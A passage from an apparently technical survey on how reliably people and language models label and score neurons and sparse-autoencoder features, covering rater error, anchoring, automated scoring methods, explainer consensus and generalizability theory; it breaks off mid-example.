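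where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's activation on picture $i$ and $\bar c_i$ the presence of the concept, both in standard deviations from their averages. For a rare concept, the few pictures that show it and strongly activate the unit make up most of the sum.

Importance sampling draws such pictures more often and gives them proportionally less weight in the average, so a picture with 50 times its usual chance of selection counts one-fiftieth as much. The estimate varies least if each picture's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its term. Because $\bar c_i$ is unknown until the workers have marked the pictures, the researchers used a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They gave the probabilities based on SigLIP a weight of 80% and equal probabilities for all pictures a weight of 20%. Because of the 20%, no picture can count more than five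 times as much as in a random sample, which limits the damage when SigLIP scores a matching picture too low.

The method needed about 13 times fewer pictures for the same accuracy, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. With 180 pictures per neuron, the average error fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognizes almost perfectly, and only from 27.1% to 26.8% for concepts that it recognizes little better than chance.

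In a test with ten neurons, nine workers marked each picture, and about 23% of their marks were wrong when checked against the dataset's own annotations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) gave the team's first estimate, 13% from five neurons, so the error rate seems to depend on the sample.

Errors at this rate do the most harm when the concept is rare. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show the concept, a worker who is wrong 23% of the time would mark about 8 of those 10 and 228 of the other 990. The measured correlation would shrink to about an eighth of its true value, from 0.8 to 0.1 for example.

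The researchers therefore had several workers mark each picture and used Bayes' rule to combine their answers. If $y$ out of $m$ workers say yes, each is wrong with probability $\eta$, and the concept has a prior probability $\beta$ of being present, then the probability that it is present is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

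With a rater error rate of $\eta = 0.23$ and a prior probability of $\beta = 0.05$, three yeses out of three give a probability of 0.66, two give 0.15 and one gives 0.02. A majority vote would have treated two yeses as a certain yes.

In another version, $\beta$ is SigLIP's estimate for the particular picture. If SigLIP gives a 90% probability that the concept is present and two of three workers say it isn't, the combined estimate is still 0.73. The evaluation then relies less on human judgment and can favor labels chosen with SigLIP. Linear Explanations, one of the five labeling methods in the study, chooses labels this way. Its average correlation on vision transformer neurons was 0.10 with the fixed prior and 0.25 with SigLIP's. For CLIP-Dissect, which uses a different model, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.16. Better noise reduction, rather than bias, may explain part of both increases.

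In the main study, three workers marked each of 180 pictures per label, which cost $2.16 per label. From the ten-neuron test, the researchers expected the measured correlation to be off by about 25% on average with the fixed prior, or 20% with SigLIP's. A true correlation of 0.20, about the average for the best method, would then typically be measured as roughly 0.15 or 0.25. This is precise enough to compare labeling methods over 100 neurons in each of two networks, as the study did, but not to separate two labels with similar scores.

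Agreement among the workers was low:

| Who marked the pictures | Concepts | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the researchers | Ten clear concepts | 0.77 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | The same ten concepts | 0.40 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Automated labels for ResNet-50 neurons | 0.27 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Automated labels for vision transformer neurons | 0.19 |

The ten concepts were clear enough for careful people to agree on, so most of the gap between 0.77 and 0.40 comes from the workers. The lower values for automated labels are harder to interpret, because some of those labels, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were impossible to apply, and kappa also falls when fewer pictures show the concept.

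A kappa of 0.40 is also too high for the error model behind the Bayesian formula. If every worker were wrong about a random 23% of the pictures, kappa could not exceed 0.29, by the earlier formula for two equally accurate raters. So workers probably tended to make mistakes on the same pictures, although a large difference between the rates of misses and false alarms could also raise kappa. If the mistakes are shared, three matching answers are weaker evidence than the Bayesian formula implies. Letting the error rate vary between pictures did not improve the researchers' results.

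### Pairs of trained annotators

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied which kinds of features in a language model predict human brain activity. GPT-4 labeled each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction (tracking the model's uncertainty about the next word) or other. Two graduate students in computational linguistics then checked 500 features per layer, 100 from each category. Their kappa was 0.81. With five equally common categories, chance agreement is about 20%, so they must have agreed on about 85% of the features.

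Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.83 for the four named categories but only 0.58 for "other", which includes features that GPT-4 found uninterpretable. Raters evidently found it easier to agree that a feature is syntactic than that it has no particular meaning. The lower agreement matters because researchers first want to know whether a feature has any clear meaning.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that describes both the text that activates a feature and the words the feature makes more likely. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The agent also explains how the two are connected. Two researchers rated 40 of these explanations without seeing the automated scores or each other's answers. They rated plausibility from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, and classified the relation between input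 and output as "Equivalent", "Shift" (a different but related concept) or "Break" (no clear connection).

The raters agreed on pass or fail for 37 of the 40 features (a kappa of 0.83) but on the relation for only 28 (0.58). With so few features, the rough 95% intervals for kappa are 0.64 to 1 and 0.38 to 0.78, so the true difference could be small. The sample was chosen to include explanations with low, middling and high automated scores, and raters would probably agree less often about a set of explanations that all look reasonable.

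Two of the paper's examples suggest why the relation is hard to classify. One feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai", which counts as a shift. Another responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone", which counts as equivalent. Both features respond to a general topic and promote specific examples of it. Liu and colleagues classified 215 features with help from a language model, reviewed the classifications, and report that 70.7% of the features are not equivalent. This figure would change little if the two raters mostly disagreed about "Shift" and "Break", but it could change considerably if they disagreed about "Equivalent" and "Shift".

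### Raising agreement without improving labels

The graduate students were checking categories that GPT-4 had already assigned. People who see a proposed answer tend to shift their own toward it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose two raters working alone agree with each other on 70% of features, and each agrees with the proposed answers on 70%. If each accepts the proposed answer without thinking half the time, their agreement with each other rises to about 78%, even though their judgment hasn't improved.

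The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from a different task, the grammatical analysis of sentences. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) had five students work on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it, while two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyzes grammar. Both parsers matched the human analysis on about 82% of the words, but they matched the corrected versions of their own output on 89% and 88%. The fifth student compared the versions without knowing their source and preferred the one written from scratch in 57% to 64% of disagreements, so anchoring had made the analyses somewhat worse.

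Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found strong anchoring in subjective tasks too, with 410 annotators. Suggestions from a language model made the annotators more confident but no faster, and shifted the distribution of their answers. Language models appeared more accurate when evaluated against these answers.

Suggestions can also reduce careless variation. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people who marked the start and end of events in videos agreed more closely with suggestions (0.67, where 1 is perfect) than without them (0.62), and stayed just as close to the consensus. But that consensus included the assisted annotators' own answers. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) has a more informative comparison, between experts who had suggestions and experts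 who did not. The assisted experts agreed more with one another and moved toward the model's answers, but they agreed with unassisted experts about as well as unassisted experts agreed among themselves. A study of feature labels could make the same comparison by hiding the proposed label from half of its raters.

Discussion also raises agreement. The three psychologists who judged personality features settled their disagreements and ended with one verdict per feature, so only their kappa of 0.74 from before that process measures reliability. Discussion can correct mistakes when one rater notices something the others missed, but it can also produce a rule that another group would not have adopted. The students in the grammar experiment had trained together for two months and met weekly, and Berzak and colleagues acknowledge that such shared work increases agreement. A researcher would need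 a second group that has never met the first to find out how much a consensus depends on the group.

Leaving out unclear units is an even simpler way to raise agreement. If two raters agree on 95 of 100 clear units and 60 of 100 unclear ones, dropping the unclear ones raises agreement from 78% to 95% without changing any label. Similarly, Guo and colleagues report a kappa above 0.74 in their abstract, but this holds only without the "other" category. The ten concepts in the Mechanical Turk test were also deliberately clear. That is reasonable for measuring workers' mistakes, but the resulting 23% probably underestimates mistakes on vaguer labels.

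### Rater error or an ambiguous unit

Two people may disagree about whether a label fits a unit because one of them made a mistake, the label is vague, or the unit responds to several things. A single overall verdict from each person can't distinguish these cases. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises the related objection that scoring units through written labels makes it hard to tell a poor label from a unit that is hard to interpret.

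Raters who mark individual inputs, for example by deciding whether a picture shows a lizard, don't have to interpret the unit. They may still be careless or unsure what counts as a lizard. If their combined marks are reliable but correlate poorly with the unit's activations, the label is wrong or incomplete. If every sensible label correlates poorly, the unit itself is probably ambiguous. In *C²R* (2026), three people instead used the labels to predict when each of 30 features would be active. Each prediction has a right answer, but an error may be due to either the rater or the label.

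To separate careless raters from vague labels, a researcher can include pictures with known answers and collect many ratings of each. If nine workers each make independent mistakes 23% of the time, they should split five to four on about 12% of pictures, and eight of them should almost never choose the wrong answer. Many more five-to-four splits than that would suggest that the label is vague or the pictures are unclear. If large majorities often contradict the known answer, that answer may be wrong or the workers may share a misunderstanding.

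It also helps to show people some items again later, as the 2019 study of experts did with 50 texts. Someone who answers carelessly will often give a different answer the second time. If people repeat their own answers but differ from one another, they probably understand the label differently.

Researchers can apply this to whole units if several people judge every unit and repeat some of their judgments. A strict rater will give lower ratings across all units, while raters who are otherwise consistent and usually agree will disagree about an ambiguous unit. If two raters each judge a unit only once, as in the studies of feature categories and input-output relations, researchers can tell whether one rater is stricter overall, but not whether a particular disagreement would happen again.

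## Agreement between automated explainers and scorers

A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, far more than people can rate, so language models usually write the labels and also score them. Researchers can ask a model for the same judgment repeatedly, which makes reliability easy to test, but two models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

### What the scores measure

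Four automated scores are in common use:

- **Simulation.** This is the score that OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL, the correlation between predicted and actual activations at each token.
- **Detection.** The scorer tells texts that activate the unit from others. The score is usually the share of correct decisions.
- **Fuzzing.** Each text has some tokens marked, either those that activate the unit or others. The scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
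- **Purity.** A model rates how clearly each text expresses the concept in the label. The score is high if the unit's strongest activations are confined to texts that express it.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing partly to save money. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and simulation about $3,600.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced purity. A model rates 500 texts from 0 (concept absent) to 2 (clearly present). The researchers drop the texts rated 1 and rank the rest by how strongly each activates the unit. Purity is the average precision of this ranking. *FADE* also measures clarity. A model writes new texts from the label, and clarity is $|2A-1|$, where $A$ is the probability that such a text activates the unit more than an ordinary text does.

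Scores with the same name are not always comparable. A random ranking has a purity equal to the share of rated texts that express the concept, so purity depends on how researchers choose the texts. Puri and colleagues take 50 of their 500 texts from the unit's strongest activations, while *Semantic Regexes* (2025) lists 50 positive and 50 random examples per label. Van der Ben and colleagues report detection as an AUC instead of a share of correct decisions. With yes-or-no answers, the two are equal if half the sampled texts are activating, but can differ otherwise.

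### Choices in the pipeline

Generating and scoring a label requires choosing the examples to show, the explainer, the prompt and the scorer. Paulo and colleagues varied these choices on more than 500 autoencoder features, and Puri and colleagues did so on 1,000.

| Choice | Median detection score (Paulo and colleagues) | Average purity (Puri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 10: 0.71; 40: 0.74; 60: 0.73 | 5: 0.67; 15: 0.69; 50: 0.71 |
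| Source of examples | Strongest activations: 0.72; whole range: 0.74 | Not varied |
| Explainer | Llama 8B: 0.70; Llama 70B: 0.74; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.75; a person: 0.74 | Llama 1B: 0.35; Llama 8B: 0.66; Llama 70B: 0.70; GPT-4o: 0.73 |
| Prompt | Without activation values: 0.73; with them: 0.74; with step-by-step reasoning: 0.73 | No sample answers: 0.70; 20 sample answers: 0.73 |
| Scorer | Llama 8B: 0.70; Llama 70B: 0.74; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.72 | Not varied |

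A random label gets a detection score of about 0.51. Except for using small models, none of these choices changes the median score by more than about 0.04. But individual labels can change a lot even when the median is stable.

A feature's score can change a lot with the examples used to write its label, even when the median over all features barely changes. Paulo and colleagues describe two such features. For one, the strongest activations led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things, with a detection score of 0.74. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a broader label that also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and detection rose to 0.93. For the other feature, the strongest activations led to a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles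 that scored 0.54. The median over all features differed by only 0.02. Paulo and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such changes are. Measuring that requires relabeling and rescoring the same features, as van der Ben and colleagues did with different explainers, example draws, corpora and prompt wordings.

The best labeling method can also depend on the score. Paulo and colleagues tried an embedding score, which measures how well similarity to the label separates activating texts from others. Labels based on the strongest activations had the highest embedding score (0.70, against 0.68 for labels based on examples from the whole range), but the whole-range labels did better on detection. Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels with a simple list of each feature's distinctive words. Neuronpedia's labels had higher purity (0.60 against 0.53),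 but the word lists had higher responsiveness (0.72 against 0.67). Responsiveness is calculated by applying the clarity formula to the rated natural texts.

The choice of scorer matters most for texts where the concept is partly present. Puri and colleagues took GPT-4o's ratings as the reference and checked how often other models gave the same rating. GPT-4o mini matched 93% of the 0s (concept absent) and 79% of the 2s (clearly present), but only 45% of the 1s (partly present). Even with 93% agreement on the 0s, GPT-4o mini gave a higher rating to roughly 16,000 of the approximately 243,000 texts that GPT-4o rated 0. That is almost as many as the approximately 20,000 texts that GPT-4o rated 2. Any of those 16,000 that GPT-4o mini rated 2 would count as expressing the concept and change the purity.

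Paulo and colleagues found almost no gain from using an explainer better than Llama 70B, but more recent explainers have done better on a harder test. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write texts from each label and checked whether the texts activated the feature. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the success rate was 21% for labels by GPT-4o mini, 39% for GPT-5 and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At one layer of Gemma-2-27B, however, GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini (35% against 38%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44%.

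### One label, several scores

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels with several methods. The rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. If detection and simulation scores were roughly normally distributed, that correlation would mean that only about 30% of the top tenth of labels by simulation were also in the top tenth by detection.

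Some of this disagreement is scorer error. On a smaller set of 100 features, the correlation between detection and simulation scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama as the simulation scorer. Much of the rest arises because the scores measure different things. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. When "is needed" was marked in a sentence, the scorer correctly classified the words as fitting the label. But nearly every sentence has such a verb, so the label doesn't help predict which texts activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to distinguish marked web addresses from other marked words, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the address activate the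 feature.

A label can also get a high score because someone optimized the explainer for that score. Puri and colleagues examined published labels for Llama 3.1 8B neurons. The developers of the model that wrote these labels had trained it on the labels with the best simulation scores. The 10% of published labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels have higher purity than Neuronpedia's (0.69 against 0.60), but the same concern applies to them because Puri and colleagues used FADE to refine the prompt.

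### High scores for wrong labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al.) tested 300 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron was active for 64% of them. The researchers also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and the label covered 50% of those. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56. Its correlation with the original simulation score was −0.1.

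The correlation would probably be low even if simulation scores were informative overall, because every label in the sample scored between 0.8 and 1. The labels do contain information, since labels paired with neurons at random had an F1 of 0.00. The test was also stricter than OpenAI's claim about these labels. That claim concerned the strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Still, their result means that among high-scoring labels, a higher score does not indicate a more accurate label.

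They use a small example to explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation score used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", and the scorer correctly predicts high activations there. It makes a mistake only if "2001" also turns up somewhere. If a share $n$ of all texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is

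$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that the label is tested on such a text, so it would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time even though half of it is wrong. The true share of perfect scores is somewhat lower, because texts about 2000 may well mention 2001 too. In Huang and colleagues' test, half of the words would be "2001", and the neuron would be active for only 50% of all the words tested.

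Detection has the same weakness. With 100 random texts, the chance of including at least one "2001" rises to about 10%, but one mistake in 200 decisions lowers the score by only 0.005. The opposite error, a label that is too narrow, is much easier to notice. Suppose a neuron fires equally on "2000" and "2001", which are equally common, and the label mentions only "2000". A scorer that never makes mistakes would then give these results:

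| Score | Too broad: "2000 and 2001" for a neuron that fires only on "2000" | Too narrow: "2000" for a neuron that fires on both |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | About 1 | 0.71 |
| Detection | About 1 | 0.75 |
| Fuzzing | About 1 | 0.75 |
| Purity | About 1 | 0.5 |
| Clarity (ties count as half) | 0.5 | About 1 |

Only clarity shows when a label is too broad, because it uses texts written from the label instead of texts drawn at random. Puri and colleagues found a real example in a feature that is labeled "belt" but responds to the phrase "under someone's belt". The label has high purity but low clarity. Paulo and colleagues suggest making detection harder by testing labels on texts that activate similar features. For the "2000" neuron, these might include the texts about 2001 that a random sample lacks.

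### Consensus among explainers

If no single score is enough, a researcher could instead ask several explainers and trust the labels on which they agree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool on this idea and applied it to 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature has three labels, from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A program splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar embeddings into clusters. If explainer $e$ wrote $p_e$ phrases, each has a weight of $1/p_e$, so a long label counts no more than a short one. For cluster $k$, with phrases from $E_k$ of the $N$ explainers, the score is

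$$S_k = \frac{E_k - 1}{N-1}\sum_{\text{phrases in } k} \frac{1}{p_e}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k S_k$$

and $S$ is the consensus score for the feature. Suppose one explainer writes "legal text", another writes "legal language, often in contracts", and the third writes "formal writing". The first two share a cluster, which gets $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \frac{1}{2}) = 0.75$. The other two phrases stand alone and get 0, so the consensus is 0.25. It would be 1 if every phrase were in a cluster shared by all three explainers.

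Three researchers experienced in interpretability used the tool for about two hours each. They saw the activating texts, the three labels, the consensus clusters, and the fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. They sorted features into five categories: well explained, two kinds of incomplete label, features that split one concept arbitrarily between them, and "noisy" features that respond to nothing coherent. Each sorted about 100 features by hand, and a classifier trained on these decisions sorted the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained, and most of the others were noisy.

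To check the results, one of the DECODE researchers categorized the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The table shows how well different methods matched these categories. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores only, with fixed cutoffs | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's decisions | 0.37–0.41 |
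| One expert, decisions by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, the classifier's decisions only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' decisions were much better than the automatic rule, which classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. But the rule was lenient, accepting labels with an average score above 0.35, although Kim and colleagues give 0.5 as chance level for each score. The 0.62 for the combined experts is also weak evidence about the full set of features, because the test included only features that an expert had sorted by hand. The classifier's 0.23 to 0.29 is more relevant to the remaining 16,000 or so, though the test features were harder than average. The reference categories may be anchored to Claude Opus 4.8's judgments, since the researcher consulted reasons it had written before settling each category.

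The three experts agreed moderately well, with kappas between 0.48 and 0.66, and differed mainly in how readily they called a feature noisy. They made little use of the scores, but all relied on the consensus clusters to understand features. One expert read the clusters before the activating texts. Kim and colleagues attribute three changed decisions to anchoring and recommend looking at the texts first.

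### Shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues treat each explainer as an independent coder, but concede that agreement may reflect shared biases. Agreement is much stronger evidence that a label is right when the explainers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of three explainers is right about 70% of features, their mistakes are independent, and two wrong labels match one time in ten. All three then agree on 34% of features, and over 99.9% of the labels they agree on are right. Now suppose a shared bias leads all three to the same wrong label for 15% of features, while each is still right about 70% overall. They then agree on 62% of features, but only 76% of those labels are right.

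Explainers can all be misled by the same unrepresentative examples. If they see only English text, for instance, they could all miss that Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature doesn't respond to French. Language models may also share a bias from training. Puri and colleagues warn that a model might name only the concept when a feature responds to English text, but add the language when it responds to another. Explainers with this bias would agree on "living rooms" even if they had seen French examples, and adding another explainer would not help.

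DECODE includes at least one case in which an expert rejected a label taken from the explainers' consensus. The expert could see no pattern in the texts that activated the feature and adopted the consensus phrase "careful examination of records", but rejected it after rereading the texts and finding that several didn't fit. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate. The study also doesn't isolate how well consensus alone predicts a good label, because the experts saw it together with the other evidence.

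Disagreement between explainers is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues took the GPT and Gemini labels from Neuronpedia, which had generated them from different inputs than Llama received, so two labels may differ because of the examples or because of the model. A study could separate these effects by giving every explainer the same several sets of examples.

A model may also give higher scores to labels in its own wording. Llama both wrote and scored labels in DECODE. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is small for detection and fuzzing. With Llama as the scorer, the median detection score was 0.74 for Llama's own labels, 0.75 for Claude's and 0.74 for a person's. In simulation, the person's labels scored highest, at 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Llama's.

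The best protection against mistakes shared by the explainer and scorer is a check that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. He et al. test a label by measuring how strongly text written from it activates the feature. One Gemma-2-9B feature had a Neuronpedia label about coding syntax and web development, but a text about HTML written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. A text written from a label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. A model comparing the wording of the two labels might well have found them similar, since both are about programming. He et al. trained their explainer to write labels that produce high activations, which partly explains its advantage on this test, but the broader label's failure is still informative.

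In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) classified features as semantic or not by calculating from the network's weights which words each feature promotes, and checking whether these words are similar in spelling and meaning. A language model that wasn't shown the results agreed with the classification at an average kappa of 0.83, which corresponds to agreement on about 92% of features because half of the sample was semantic. This is better evidence than agreement between two language models, which can share a bias about how to describe text. But noticing that ten words are related is much easier than writing a label that predicts when a feature is active.

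### Language models compared with people

Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels fit texts that activated the features. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The embedding score, which takes the least compute, had one of the lowest correlations, at 0.32.

*C²R* appears to report much closer agreement. People's predictions of which texts would activate a feature matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.74. Three people and the model took the same test on 30 features. For each feature, each of them read 15 activating texts, wrote a label, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it.

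Both figures can be right because they measure agreement on different things. The 97.3% is about individual texts, and the 0.74 is about which features got higher scores. With 15 texts per feature, a match of 97.3% means that a person and the model differed on about 0.4 texts per feature. Each difference changes one of the two scores by 1/15, or 0.067. If these differences are as likely to favor the person as the model, the variance of the gap between the two scores is about

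$$0.4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.0018$$

When two sets of scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. With $r = 0.74$, this gives a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.06, which is plausible because the average scores in the study's main comparison were mostly near 0.92, leaving little room for features to differ. With so little spread, a single changed prediction could move a feature far up or down the ranking. If the standard deviation had been 0.15, the same 97.3% match would have produced a correlation of 0.96.

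The prevalence paradox, in which a rare category produces a low kappa despite high agreement, is probably not the cause. In the study's sample prompt, about a third of the 15 texts mention something round, the concept in the label. At that rate, a 97.3% match corresponds to a kappa of about 0.94.

The correlations for the three people were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. With only 30 features, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.52 to 0.87, so the differences between the people could be due to chance. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the scorer, its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94 for five autoencoder designs, and the ranking of the designs did not change. Both models come from OpenAI, so this comparison is unlikely to reveal mistakes they share.

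The 97.3% is reassuring for researchers who compare the average scores of two autoencoders, because scattered differences of this size mostly cancel out over many features. The 0.74 is more relevant to anyone using the scores to pick individual features.

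## Generalizability theory applied to labels

A feature's score depends on the threshold, the dataset, the explainer and the scorer, but a kappa or an ICC usually accounts for only one of them. Close agreement among five scorers on one corpus doesn't show how well the same labels would score on another. Generalizability theory divides the error in a measurement among several sources in a single analysis. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave it its standard form in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), with psychological and educational tests in mind.

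### Objects, facets and universes

Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, illustrate the theory with a study of 20 people who had lived through a disaster. Two interviewers each questioned all 20, and two raters scored every interview for symptoms such as anxiety. The survivors are the object of measurement, because the researchers wanted to tell them apart. The interviewers and raters are facets, conditions that the researchers could have chosen differently while still measuring the same thing. For anxiety, the variance components were:

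| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Survivors | 1.84 |
| Interviewers | 0.49 |
| Raters | 0.21 |
| Survivors × interviewers | 1.82 |
| Survivors × raters | 0.27 |
| Interviewers × raters | 0.03 |
| Residual | 1.58 |

The interviewer component of 0.49 means that one interviewer's results showed more anxiety overall. The interaction of 1.82 is more serious because it means the two interviewers ranked the survivors differently. Raters contributed much less error. An interviewer determines what evidence the raters see, much as a probe dataset determines what an explainer sees of a unit's behavior. A study that compared only raters would therefore have missed the largest source of error.

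This design is crossed because every combination of survivor, interviewer and rater occurs. In a nested design, each survivor might have a different interviewer, so nobody could tell whether a high score came from an anxious survivor or from an interviewer who draws out anxiety. Cronbach and colleagues usually recommended crossed designs for estimating the components. Studies of labels are often nested, such as when raters divide the features among themselves or when explainers receive different examples, as in DECODE.

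Investigators also have to decide which conditions are acceptable. In *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) imagines an investigator who would let any college instructor with a PhD in English grade an essay. The results would be of little use to another investigator, who might be interested in high school teachers. Brennan calls the full set of acceptable conditions the universe of admissible observations. The universe of generalization is the set that a particular conclusion is supposed to cover, and it may be narrower. For a label, it could be "any good explainer, on English web text" or "any good explainer, on any text". A unit's universe score is its average over the universe of generalization, and reliability is how well the observed score represents this average.

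### The model and its two coefficients

Let $X_{ntdr}$ be the score of the label that unit $n$ gets with threshold $t$, dataset $d$ and rater $r$. Here $r$ stands for an explainer and scorer together, though a study that varied them separately would treat them as two facets. The score is the sum of an overall average $\mu$ and fifteen effects:

$$\begin{aligned} X_{ntdr} = \mu &+ \nu_n + \nu_t + \nu_d + \nu_r \\ &+ \nu_{nt} + \nu_{nd} + \nu_{nr} + \nu_{td} + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{dr} \\ &+ \nu_{ntd} + \nu_{ntr} + \nu_{ndr} + \nu_{tdr} + \nu_{ntdr,e} \end{aligned}$$

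The first row holds the main effects. If labels in general score higher on Wikipedia than on computer code, the difference belongs to $\nu_d$. If one unit's label does well on Wikipedia and badly on code while other units show the opposite, the difference belongs to $\nu_{nd}$. The last term combines the four-way interaction with whatever the model leaves out, because separating the two requires repeating the measurement under identical conditions. The total variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of the fifteen effects.

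Researchers estimate these components in what Brennan calls a G study. They then use them in a decision study, or D study, to predict how reliable a different design would be. Suppose the new design averages each unit's score over $m_t$ thresholds, $m_d$ datasets and $m_r$ raters, with every combination present. Averaging shrinks each component by the number of conditions it is averaged over. For ranking units, the error variance is

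$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{nt}}{m_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{nd}}{m_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_{nr}}{m_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ntd}}{m_t m_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ntr}}{m_t m_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ndr}}{m_d m_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ntdr,e}}{m_t m_d m_r}$$

Only components that involve the unit appear, since a dataset that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking. It does matter for an acceptance cutoff, so the absolute error variance $\sigma^2_\Delta$ also includes the other components:

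$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_t}{m_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_d}{m_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_r}{m_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{td}}{m_t m_d} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tr}}{m_t m_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{dr}}{m_d m_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{tdr}}{m_t m_d m_r}$$

The generalizability coefficient $G$ and the index of dependability $\Phi$ are the corresponding shares of variance:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_n}{\sigma^2_n + \sigma^2_\delta}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_n}{\sigma^2_n + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

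When raters are the only facet, $G$ is the consistency intraclass correlation (ICC) and $\Phi$ is the absolute-agreement ICC. For a single rating from Shrout and Fleiss's judges, $G$ is therefore 0.71 and $\Phi$ is 0.29. If every unit has its own raters, differences in the raters' general harshness also add error to the ranking, so $G$ and $\Phi$ are equal.

$G$ and $\Phi$ can differ considerably for language-model raters. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of managers answering analysts' questions on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34% of the variance came from differences between transcripts, 33% from some models giving higher scores than others, and 32% from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. Those averages imply a $G$ of 0.52 and a $\Phi$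 of 0.34 for a single model. When the scores from all seven models were averaged, $G$ reached 0.80 for ten measures, but $\Phi$ reached it for only five.

More precise instructions didn't help. For one measure, Boustanifar and Mansouri told the models to count names, dates, amounts and other specific words, then divide the total by the length of the text. Only 4% of the variance in these scores came from the transcripts, compared with 74% for sentiment.

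### An invented example

The components in this table are invented, and all the others are zero.

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Unit | 0.40 |
| Unit × threshold | 0.05 |
| Unit × dataset | 0.25 |
| Unit × rater | 0.10 |
| Residual | 0.20 |
| Dataset | 0.05 |
| Rater | 0.05 |

Suppose a researcher uses one threshold, four datasets and two raters, which makes eight ratings per unit. Then

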